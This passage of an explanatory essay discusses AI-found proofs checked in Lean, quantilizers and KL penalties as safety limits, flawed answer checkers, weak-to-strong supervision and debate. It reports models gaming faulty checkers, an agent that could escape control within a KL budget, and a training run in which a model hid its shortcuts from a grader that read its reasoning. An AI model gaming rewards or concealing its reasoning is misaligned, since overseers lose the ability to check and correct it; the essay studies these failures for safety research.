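Other researchers responded before those meetings. OpenAI had released a proof in Lean, the proof assistant that also supplies the reward for training theorem provers. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow, who had not personally verified the proof, wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, accepting a somewhat slower algorithm for the sake of clarity. Within weeks, others were building on the result. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) uses the new 3-SAT algorithms to show that an ordinary deterministic machine can simulate any multitape nondeterministic Turing machine in subexponential time.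 A nondeterministic Turing machine is an idealised computer that can follow many guesses at once.

Without a formal proof, a referee would have had good reason to doubt a long, unreadable argument against a hypothesis that had stood for 27 years, because a hidden mistake would have seemed more likely than the conclusion. Lean removes most of this reason for doubt. A false statement has almost no chance of passing its check, so a proof that passes can be convincing even if its conclusion seemed very unlikely beforehand. The check does not depend on the referee's opinion of the conclusion or of whoever wrote the argument.

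People must still make sure that the formal statement means what the paper says. Szeider examined OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, as any subexponential algorithm would. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models wrote a separate Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared the formal version with the printed one. Lean's check of the steps is equally reliable when the same model writes and reviews the proof. But comparing the two texts takes judgement, and models with the same training may misread a definition in the same way.

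A formal proof also does not give people an understanding of the argument. On the preprint site Hexagon, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". Computer scientists thus accepted that the hypothesis was false before most of them knew why. The simpler proofs and the planned meetings address the need to understand the argument.

### A check that takes minutes, and a claim that was true but not new

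A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in July 2026 and needed neither a panel of experts nor a long formal proof. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. At each point, the map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never flattens a small region. The conjecture was that such a map can always be undone by another map of the same kind.

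A single map with a constant determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output would refute the conjecture, because such a map has no inverse. A small example uses arithmetic in which 2 equals 0, so the only numbers are 0 and 1. The map f(x) = x − x² has derivative 1 − 2x, which plays the role of the determinant and equals 1 everywhere because 2 is 0. Yet f(0) and f(1) are both 0. Mathematicians had long known that the conjecture fails in this kind of arithmetic, and the open question was about ordinary numbers. The formulas there are longer, but anyone with a computer algebra program can check a counterexample the same way, by computing the determinant and substituting two inputs, even if they had been sure the conjecture was true.

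People had good reason to be suspicious of surprising results from AI companies. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. The model had actually found solutions already in the literature, as *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) recounts. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Live in the Future, and Weil took the post down.

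Lean would not have prevented this mistake, because the solutions could all have passed a formal check and the claim that they were new would still have been false. Checking whether a solution is new requires knowing or searching the literature, which Bloom was well placed to do because he keeps a record of these problems. A formal proof can therefore replace expert judgement about whether an answer is correct, but not about whether it is original or important. Wood raises a related concern that the unit distance paper did not properly cite earlier work containing closely related ideas.

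The episode also gave people more reason to doubt OpenAI's next announcement. Seven months later, mathematicians nonetheless accepted the unit distance result, and Bloom was one of the nine authors who wrote about it. The company's record no longer mattered much because mathematicians could read the proof. If OpenAI had said its model had found a counterexample without showing it, disbelief would have been the better response.

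### The missing count of failures

Neither refutation tested a typicality penalty, because nobody trained the same model with penalties of different strengths and compared how often it found the answer. The models also differed from human mathematicians in ways other than their expectations. Bloom credits the model with superhuman patience and knowledge of a vast range of techniques, and Tsimerman suspects that AI systems can explore complicated constructions for longer without becoming overwhelmed. The models would probably have had some of the same success even if human experts had been neutral about both conjectures.

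It is also unclear whether the answers were rare for the models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the probabilities their models gave to these proofs. Shankar, who read the unit distance model's written reasoning, reports that a significant majority of it went into looking for a counterexample. Shankar suggests several possible reasons, including good intuition, a willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions. An approach that surprised experts may therefore have been ordinary for the model. How much a KL penalty would have hindered the search depends on the unpublished probabilities.

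Two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis at about the same time, which is weak evidence that successful attempts are not extremely rare. If only one attempt in a million succeeded, two successes so close together would be surprising unless both companies had made an enormous number of attempts, which they may have.

Little has been published about how many attempts OpenAI's models made. Alon and colleagues say that the model generated the unit distance proof "in one shot" and that people then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to improve the presentation. This describes the run that succeeded, and they don't say how many other runs there were or how many problems the model failed to solve. Hunt (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Exponential Time Hypothesis Falls to 377 Math Results* that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results together. Litt notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics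 has come from running models through entire lists of problems and solving some portion of them. The success rate behind the 377 results would be 94% if OpenAI's models tried 400 problems, but less than 1% if they tried 40,000.

Wood warns that a published success does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof, and thinks it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. Convincing but wrong proofs do little harm to readers who can check them formally, but other readers would need to know how common such proofs are before trusting any single result.

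To judge how reliable the experts are, we also need to know how often models tried to refute a conjecture and failed, which usually goes unreported. If models had tried to disprove 1,000 widely believed conjectures and succeeded with three, expert belief would look very reliable, and little would be lost by following it. If they had tried only ten, it would look unreliable, and many more untested conjectures might be false.

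## Quantilizers: a safety proposal that accepts the loss

Lean can reject a faulty proof before it does any harm, but an AI system that acts in the world may cause lasting damage before anyone can check its plan. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for how such systems should choose plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes Taylor's example of a system whose task is to make money on the stock market. If it always takes the plan with the highest expected profit, it may crash the market, because its objective doesn't include avoiding crashes.

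Taylor's rule, called a quantilizer, ranks the options by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, such as the actions a person might take. It picks from the top 1% when q is 0.01 and imitates the person when q is 1. As q approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that a person might take. Crashing the market may have the highest estimated profit, but if people would very rarely try it, the quantilizer will rarely choose it either.

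### One inequality for breakthroughs and disasters

Let p₀(a) be the reference probability of an action a. The quantilizer goes down the ranking until the reference probabilities add up to q, then divides each of them by q so that they add up to one. Every action above the cutoff ends with probability p₀(a)/q, and every action below it ends with zero. If an action straddles the cutoff, only the part above it counts. So in every case

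p(a) ≤ p₀(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ p(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p₀(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference distribution. This bound holds no matter how the harm is spread across actions, so a developer does not need to know which actions are dangerous.

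When q is 0.01, an answer with a reference probability of one in a million has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being chosen, whether it is a breakthrough or a disaster. The table shows the results for other values of q.

| q | Highest possible probability of a one-in-a-million answer | Limit on expected harm, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
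| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 times |
| 0.000002 | 1 in 2 | 500,000 times |

A quantilizer can give the breakthrough an even chance of being chosen only if the limit on harm is so high that it is almost useless. A better breakthrough is no more likely to be chosen, because every answer above the cutoff has its probability multiplied by the same factor. If the utility estimate underrates the breakthrough enough to put it below the cutoff, it has no chance of being chosen, while a disastrous answer that the estimate overrates will usually be above the cutoff.

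No other rule can keep the guarantee and avoid the loss. If a rule raised some answer's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, and all the harm happened to lie in that answer, the rule's expected harm would exceed the limit. Any rule with the same guarantee is therefore subject to the same cap, and the quantilizer achieves the highest estimated utility possible under it. A developer who knows that a particular answer is harmless can safely exempt it from the cap, but that requires information beyond the utility estimate and the reference distribution.

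The χ² rule and Best-of-N also limit how much more likely an answer can become. For Best-of-N the limit is a factor of N, so Best-of-100 has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with q at 0.01. However, about 37% of the time Best-of-100 picks an answer from outside the top 1%.

The guarantee depends on random choice. In a 2019 blog post, *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey considers a rule that subtracts a typicality penalty from each action's score and picks the action with the highest total. That rule tends to settle on one action, which might carry all the hidden harm.

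### When the guarantee is useful

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, treats an action's true value as its estimated utility plus a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part may be very bad but can't be very good, the quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee. If hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden harms are limited, Carey proves that either pure maximising or pure imitation has a better guarantee than the quantilizer. If both are unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

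Hidden benefits can cause trouble for a quantilizer. Suppose 1 in 10,000 human actions has an ordinary score and a hidden benefit of 10,000, and another 1 in 10,000 has a high score and a hidden harm of 10,000. The two cancel out on average for someone imitating humans. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 never takes the beneficial action and takes the harmful one 100 times as often, for an average loss of 100. Taylor's own analysis similarly shows that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

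Carey's blog post, following Taylor, lists conditions for the proposal to be useful. Doing somewhat better than a human must be enough for the task. The human must convey everything important through either the utility function or the demonstrations. The system must not make very large, unnoticed benefits less frequent, and estimated utility must rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. MIRI acknowledged that a system that avoids extraordinary strategies gives up some of the benefits of advanced AI along with some of the risks.

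Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, so a system that maximised its points leaned over and fell. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better than maximisers at the intended goal. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot task with q at 0.01. In the other two, a pinball game and a car stuck in a valley, they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey didn't measure how many unusual but good strategies the quantilizers gave up.

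### Unsafe references and repeated decisions

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes quantilization as appealing because it lets a designer trust a class of actions without trusting any individual action in it, but adds that the approach "leaves a lot to be desired". The designer must still trust the reference distribution as a whole. If 1% of its actions are disasters and these have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will always choose a disaster. The bound still holds, because it allows the chance of disaster to be up to 100 times the 1% chance under the reference distribution.

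Repeated decisions weaken the bound because the multipliers compound. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, and at each step a person would take the harmful option one time in 100. The whole plan then has a reference probability of one in a million. A system that applies q = 0.01 separately at each step can multiply each of the three probabilities by 100, which makes the whole plan certain. It can also make a brilliant three-step plan certain in the same way, so the weaker protection comes with a smaller loss of rare but superior answers.

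The developer could instead apply the rule once to whole plans, which restores the original bound but makes it much tighter for long plans. If a person would take each of a plan's ten steps one time in ten, the plan's reference probability is one in ten billion, and the quantilizer can raise it to at most one in 100 million.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) offers a partial solution for sequential decisions. It treats the unknown harm as a penalty added at each step and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy under that assumption. If total harm is the sum of separate harms, applying the rule at each step can keep the total within 1/q times the reference level. The assumption fails when harm comes from a combination, as when a system buys two harmless chemicals that become poisonous when mixed.

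Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes choosing q according to how reliable the utility estimate is. The system could then search harder where its estimates are good but would have to stay closer to the reference where they are poor, as they often are for unfamiliar answers.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. One could approximate it by taking a language model trained on human text and applying the simpler rule that Sriraman and Block analysed. The guarantee would then be relative to the model's distribution, which may include things no human would do.

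### A KL penalty towards an imperfect imitator

Developers more often keep a language model near its reference with a KL penalty, which penalizes overall divergence rather than capping how much each answer's probability can rise. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 diverges from its reference by ln(1/q), or about 4.6 nats (the unit of divergence for natural logarithms). It can raise a one-in-a-million answer to at most one in 10,000, while a system that can distribute the same 4.6 nats in any way can raise a single such answer to about 38%. A KL limit of this size therefore allows a rare breakthrough to become far more likely, but it also gives much less protection against a rare disaster.

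Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the protection is weaker still when the reference is a learned imitation of the people we trust. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, and the imitator gives pressing it a probability of one in 1,000. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure, because the person's divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. An agent that always presses the button diverges from the imitator by only 6.9 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

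Cohen and colleagues explain why even an ideal imitator would leave such openings. Their imitator weighs every computer program that could have produced the human record, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For every program that predicts the human well, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and then pursues the agent's reward as effectively as possible. Both programs fit the record equally well, because the event isn't in it.

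If describing the event and the switch takes 100 extra bits, the imitator still gives the switching program about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the original. Although this weight is tiny, an agent can wait for the event and then follow the switching program for a total penalty of about 69 nats, however long it goes on acting. If high reward requires the agent to escape human control, the penalty may permit the escape that the developers wanted to prevent.

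More data helps very little. It rules out switches triggered by events that have already occurred, but simple events keep happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

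### The silent teacher

To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues had an agent play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student and also served as the agent's reference. After each student reply, another model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers designed the agent so that it could diverge from the reference by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

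When allowed to depart from Mixtral by 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the departure came early, because once the conversation had fallen silent, Mixtral also assigned a high probability to more silence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256-token limit. With 10 nats, it fell silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts in pairs, and the table shows how often it favoured the teacher with less freedom to depart from Mixtral.

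| Comparison | Less free teacher judged better | Less free teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

With a divergence of 10 nats from the reference, an agent can always do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's, but they are guessing about the training data rather than measuring it.

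Longer conversations with the same total divergence budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though the divergence per token was lower. A developer who looks only at the average divergence per token could therefore miss a lasting change that the agent made by diverging at the start.

The experiment confirms only part of the theory. Silence was simple, but not because it earned a high reward, so the results don't show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple. The ideal imitator in the proof is impossible to compute, and a rude teacher is very different from an agent that escapes control. The experiment does show that a fairly tight KL limit can allow behaviour that is simple, bad and probably very rare among humans.

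The same limit can be much more restrictive for a complicated good answer. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long and the reference gives each token a 90% chance. Producing that proof with certainty would require about 105 nats, so under a limit of 20 the agent could write it only about a fifth of the time. The proof can be worded in other ways, so producing the idea in any wording may require fewer nats. But the penalty depends on how improbable the text is, and a simple bad habit can be far more probable than a long, original argument, so a penalty can suppress good answers and still allow bad ones.

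### Asking for help instead

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and no agent with a finite KL limit can take it. As long as the true model of the human is in the set, an agent that stays within a given distance of this imitator also stays within that distance of the human.

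The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved earlier that such requests become rare over time. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues are wary of using a small group of models instead where a catastrophe is possible, since the group might leave out an important possibility.

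They also acknowledge that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and aim only for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance. The pessimistic imitator is stricter with rare answers than an ordinary one, because a single plausible model can rule out an action that all the others allow. Asking for help may not recover a lost breakthrough either, since the person who answers may never have thought of it.

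## Judging models stronger than the judge

A judge less capable than the system being judged may reject a correct but unfamiliar answer because it looks wrong, or accept an incorrect one because its flaw is hard to see. Researchers can count both errors most easily in automatic checkers, because they can later establish which answers were right.

### Correct answers in an unfamiliar form

Most training on mathematics problems uses a program that extracts a model's final answer and compares it with an answer key. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 226,000 responses that one widely used program had marked wrong. They counted a response as correct only if two language models both judged it correct. By this standard, 38.5% of the rejected responses were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. Most of the wrong rejections came from differences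 in wording, formatting or notation. For example, a model might give an inequality where the key gives the same range as an interval.

In GRPO, wrongly rejecting a correct attempt can train the model to produce it less often. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and the checker accepts only one. The accepted attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65, and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong attempts. If the checker rejects both, the model learns nothing from the problem. Early in one training run, the checker rejected every attempt for 50% of problems, while the language models did so for only 35%. The checker was therefore rejecting correct attempts on hard problems, where the model had few to learn from.

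*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured which differences in form cause checkers to reject correct answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two were different settings of the same software library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under one setting and 74.1% under the other, and adding a full stop could be enough to get a correct answer marked wrong. Real models produce such rewrites less often than Xin's test did, so these are not error rates for ordinary training.

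These checkers penalise answers written in an unfamiliar form, though the ideas may be ordinary. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports a result closer to the case of a model stronger than its judge. A model judging answers without an answer key wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest quarter. As the models writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers the judge caught fell from 68% to 17%.

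Which error is more common depends on the checker. The table gives three examples from the review.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison by fixed rules, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, on test sets with artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

### Errors that a model can learn to avoid

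The effect of a checker's errors on training depends on whether they are random or systematic. A random error has the same chance of affecting every correct answer, or every wrong one, whatever the answer looks like. If the checker accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of correct ones, a correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

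If both shares are 20%, J is 0.6. The reward still favours correct answers, but less strongly, so learning is usually slower. If J is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness.

A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer. Suppose a model writes half of its correct answers as fractions and half as decimals, and the checker rejects half of all correct answers. If the rejections are random, fractions and decimals both earn 0.5 on average, so the model can't avoid rejection by changing how it writes. If the checker instead rejects every decimal and accepts every fraction, fractions earn 1 and decimals earn 0. Training then makes fractions more common until the checker rejects almost nothing.

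In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums of decimal numbers, using a checker with faults they had built in. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models first stopped using that format and then learned the arithmetic. They ended with about the same accuracy as models trained with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which a checker rejected English and the model got past it by answering in Chinese.

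Changing the format does no harm if the format doesn't matter. But if a checker consistently rejected an unusual method, a model could avoid the rejections only by giving up the method or disguising it. The model's accuracy might recover fully on problems that a common method can also solve. The checker would also appear to have improved, because it would seldom receive the answers it used to reject. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors at both the start and the end of training, which could reveal such a change. The experiments with formats don't show how often models abandon methods.

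In practice, wrong rejections can also lower accuracy permanently. Xu and colleagues found that about 20% of attempts during training were correct answers that the checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that, in Xu and colleagues' results, fixing these errors raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. The loss may persist partly because Xu and colleagues identify 31 kinds of wrong rejection, and learning to avoid all of them would be harder for a model than learning to avoid one artificial fault.

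Wrong acceptances can do far more damage than wrong rejections, because a model can learn to produce them. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. A checker with a slight flaw of this kind may be much worse than one that often rejects correct answers, which is a strong argument for strictness during training.

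### Learning from a weaker supervisor

*Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can't supply correct answers to problems beyond human ability, or reliably judge a system's answers to them. Developers would have to train the system on judgments from someone less capable than the system.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this problem in 2023. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the student had closed:

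share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (strong model trained on true labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and a strong model trained on true labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the strong model. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about a quarter of the gap with ordinary training. It was more accurate than the labels it learned from, but training it to match them still pulled it towards the supervisor's mistakes.

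Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the label disagrees. The new loss gives weight 1 − α to matching the label and weight α to matching the answer the student already favours. Suppose the label on a yes-or-no question is "no", but the student gives "yes" a probability of 90%. Ordinary training pushes that probability towards zero. If α is 0.75, the new loss is lowest at 75%, so the student can still favour "yes". With this term, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

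The added term weakens a penalty on answers that the supervisor would not have given. This protects the student's confident mistakes as well as its confident insights, so the term helps only if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees. Burns and colleagues also had much less success at predicting which chatbot response people would prefer. Ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the gap there, which is discouraging because reward models do the same task.

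According to a later theory, in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a strong student model can surpass its weaker supervisor because the supervisor's labels draw out abilities the student acquired in its first stage of training. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in a simplified setting that the student improves at first and then stops at a level set by the supervisor's bias. If a supervisor consistently marks a certain kind of good answer as wrong, more of its labels would not remove that limit.

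More labels can even make matters worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding examples labelled by the teacher eventually eliminated the student's advantage. Kim and colleagues offer a possible reason. They deliberately mislabelled some training data and found that larger models generally learned the wrong labels better than smaller ones, so a more capable student may also be better at learning its teacher's errors.

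*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still do worse than models trained on true ones, and that confidently wrong labels do the most harm when the data change. It proposes using a model's internal activity to predict which weak labels are correct, so that training doesn't treat them all alike. This would help rare answers if the predictor could identify cases the supervisor can't judge reliably. But the predictor also learns from examples, and it may be unreliable on answers unlike any of them.

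*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained strong reward models on weak labels from one domain and tested them on others. With four training methods, their average accuracy was 5.5 to 8.1 points below that of models trained on true labels from the test domain. Models trained on true labels from the original domain also fell short by 5.2 points, so most of the shortfall came from the change of domain. Weak supervision added only about 0.2 to 2.8 points. These averages don't show whether the errors fell mainly on unusual but good responses.

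### Debate before a weaker judge

Another approach gives the weak judge help from a strong model. In debate, models argue for and against an answer, and the judge decides whether it is right. The judge may be able to check an objection that it couldn't find itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

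In Elasky and colleagues' version of debate, a strong model proposes an answer and argues for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees and explains why. Neither has to argue against its own assessment of the answer. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer without a critic. They also tested shorter formats without rebuttals, including one in which the judge saw only the proposed answer.

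Judges were scored by macro-F1 instead of accuracy because, if most answers were correct, a judge could get high accuracy by approving everything. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects with the share of its rejections that are wrong answers. The F1 score for correct answers is calculated the same way from approvals, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

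| Strong model and judge | Task | Solved alone by strong model | Solved alone by judge | Change in macro-F1 from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
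| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, and the differences for the other two could easily be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, and Elasky and colleagues treat that figure as the safer estimate. On the programming problems, giving the judge a second consultant instead of a critic didn't produce the same benefit, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain there.

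In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at spotting wrong answers than the judge was alone, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With only five pairs, it remains a hypothesis that these two features explain the success. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave almost all of the benefit.

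Elasky and colleagues also measured wrong endorsements and wrong rejections separately. For the three successful pairs, debate cut the rate of wrong endorsements by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy, while the rate of wrong rejections stayed about the same. The F1 score rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong answers, but by only 4 to 7 points for correct ones. Most of the critics' mistakes were also endorsements of wrong answers rather than invented objections to correct ones.

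On this evidence, over-endorsement was the more common problem, which counts against the view that judges mainly reject good but unusual answers. In the one exception among the successful pairs, Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct answers when it saw only the proposed answer, and its biggest change under debate was to accept more of them. Elasky and colleagues didn't sort correct answers by how unusual they were, so their results don't rule out a judge that is too lenient on average but too harsh on the few correct answers that look strange.

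A judge can both accept unsupported claims and reject supported ones. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight commercial models could tell if evidence from clinical trial reports, tables and charts supported scientific claims. In 23 of the 24 combinations of model and test, the models were better at rejecting unsupported claims than at accepting supported ones. On charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 94.8% of unsupported claims but accepted only 52.6% of supported ones.

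Liu and colleagues then wrote claims that were true in their most obvious part but contained a less obvious error, often one that a reader could find only by combining several facts. All eight models rejected fewer of these. Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate of correct rejections on charts fell from 87.3% to 60.6%. Telling that model to be stricter made it reject more true claims as well as more false ones, without making it better at telling them apart. A typicality penalty has the same limitation if it only makes a judge more reluctant to accept unfamiliar answers.

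Debate may also favour whichever side argues better. Kim and colleagues had one model defend a correct answer and another a wrong one, with GPT-4o as the judge. The judge was right 74.4% of the time when the stronger model defended the correct answer, but only 57.4% when it defended the wrong one. An unfamiliar correct answer would therefore need a capable defender, and a persuasive defence alone is weak evidence that an answer is right.

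### When a penalty teaches concealment

A judge's preferences have a different effect when they are used in training, because the model can change what the judge sees. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

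In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the run where the grader could see it. If the signs in the solutions accurately track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of that run, there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

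Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, mentioning it lowers that reward by 0.5, and an honest attempt earns 1 if it succeeds, which happens 40% of the time. The honest attempt then earns 0.4 on average, an admitted shortcut 0.5 and a silent shortcut 1. The penalty lowers the reward for admitting the shortcut but not for taking it silently.

Google penalized shortcuts, not unfamiliar reasoning, so its experiment applies to typicality penalties only by analogy. If a judge marked down reasoning that looked strange, a model might keep an unusual method but describe it in familiar terms. The model would still give the same answer, but the judge would lose the information needed to check it. The model might instead abandon the method, and Google's experiment doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

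Other evidence suggests that models can learn to get higher scores from a judge through wording. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with GRPO to score well with a process reward model, which grades each step of the reasoning. When researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. Much of the gain therefore came from how the model phrased its reasoning, and a judge who rewards familiar reasoning could easily reward familiar phrasing too.

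### What to do with an unfamiliar answer

The simplest response to an answer the judge cannot verify is to reject it. This is reasonable in training when no better test is available, because wrong acceptances can do damage if the model learns to exploit them. But rechecking rejected answers can recover some of the loss. Xu and colleagues use a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time for each training step. They also note that nobody has published how often the small model accepts wrong answers, so its risks are less clear than its benefits.

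An overseer can instead ask for the answer in a form that a program can check. A Lean proof allowed researchers to accept the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis before most of them understood it. Formal checks can also help in ordinary training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model learned only from those of its own majority answers that passed a check in Lean. It averaged 35.40% over nine tests, almost the same as the 35.56% it averaged when trained on the true answers.

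A formal check is only as reliable as the translation of the answer into formal language. When one system translated answers automatically before proving them, 84.5% of the answers it approved were correct. An audit of five collections of formal problems flagged 4,833 possible faults, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. Many answers, such as business plans and stories, have no complete formal version.

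A weak check can still be useful if it influences the decision without settling it. Gupta and Joshi describe a tool that was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved. Using its verdicts to weight votes beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but discarding every answer it rejected made results worse. The same may apply to unfamiliarity, which a judge could treat as a reason for lower confidence that other evidence can outweigh.

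In Elasky and colleagues' puzzle tests, the proposer's explanation of its answer helped judges recognise correct answers but also led them to endorse more wrong ones. Compared with consultancy, adding an independent critic reduced wrong endorsements and left wrong rejections about the same. So an overseer who asks for an explanation should also ask another model to look for flaws in it, and check that this critic is better than the judge at finding them.

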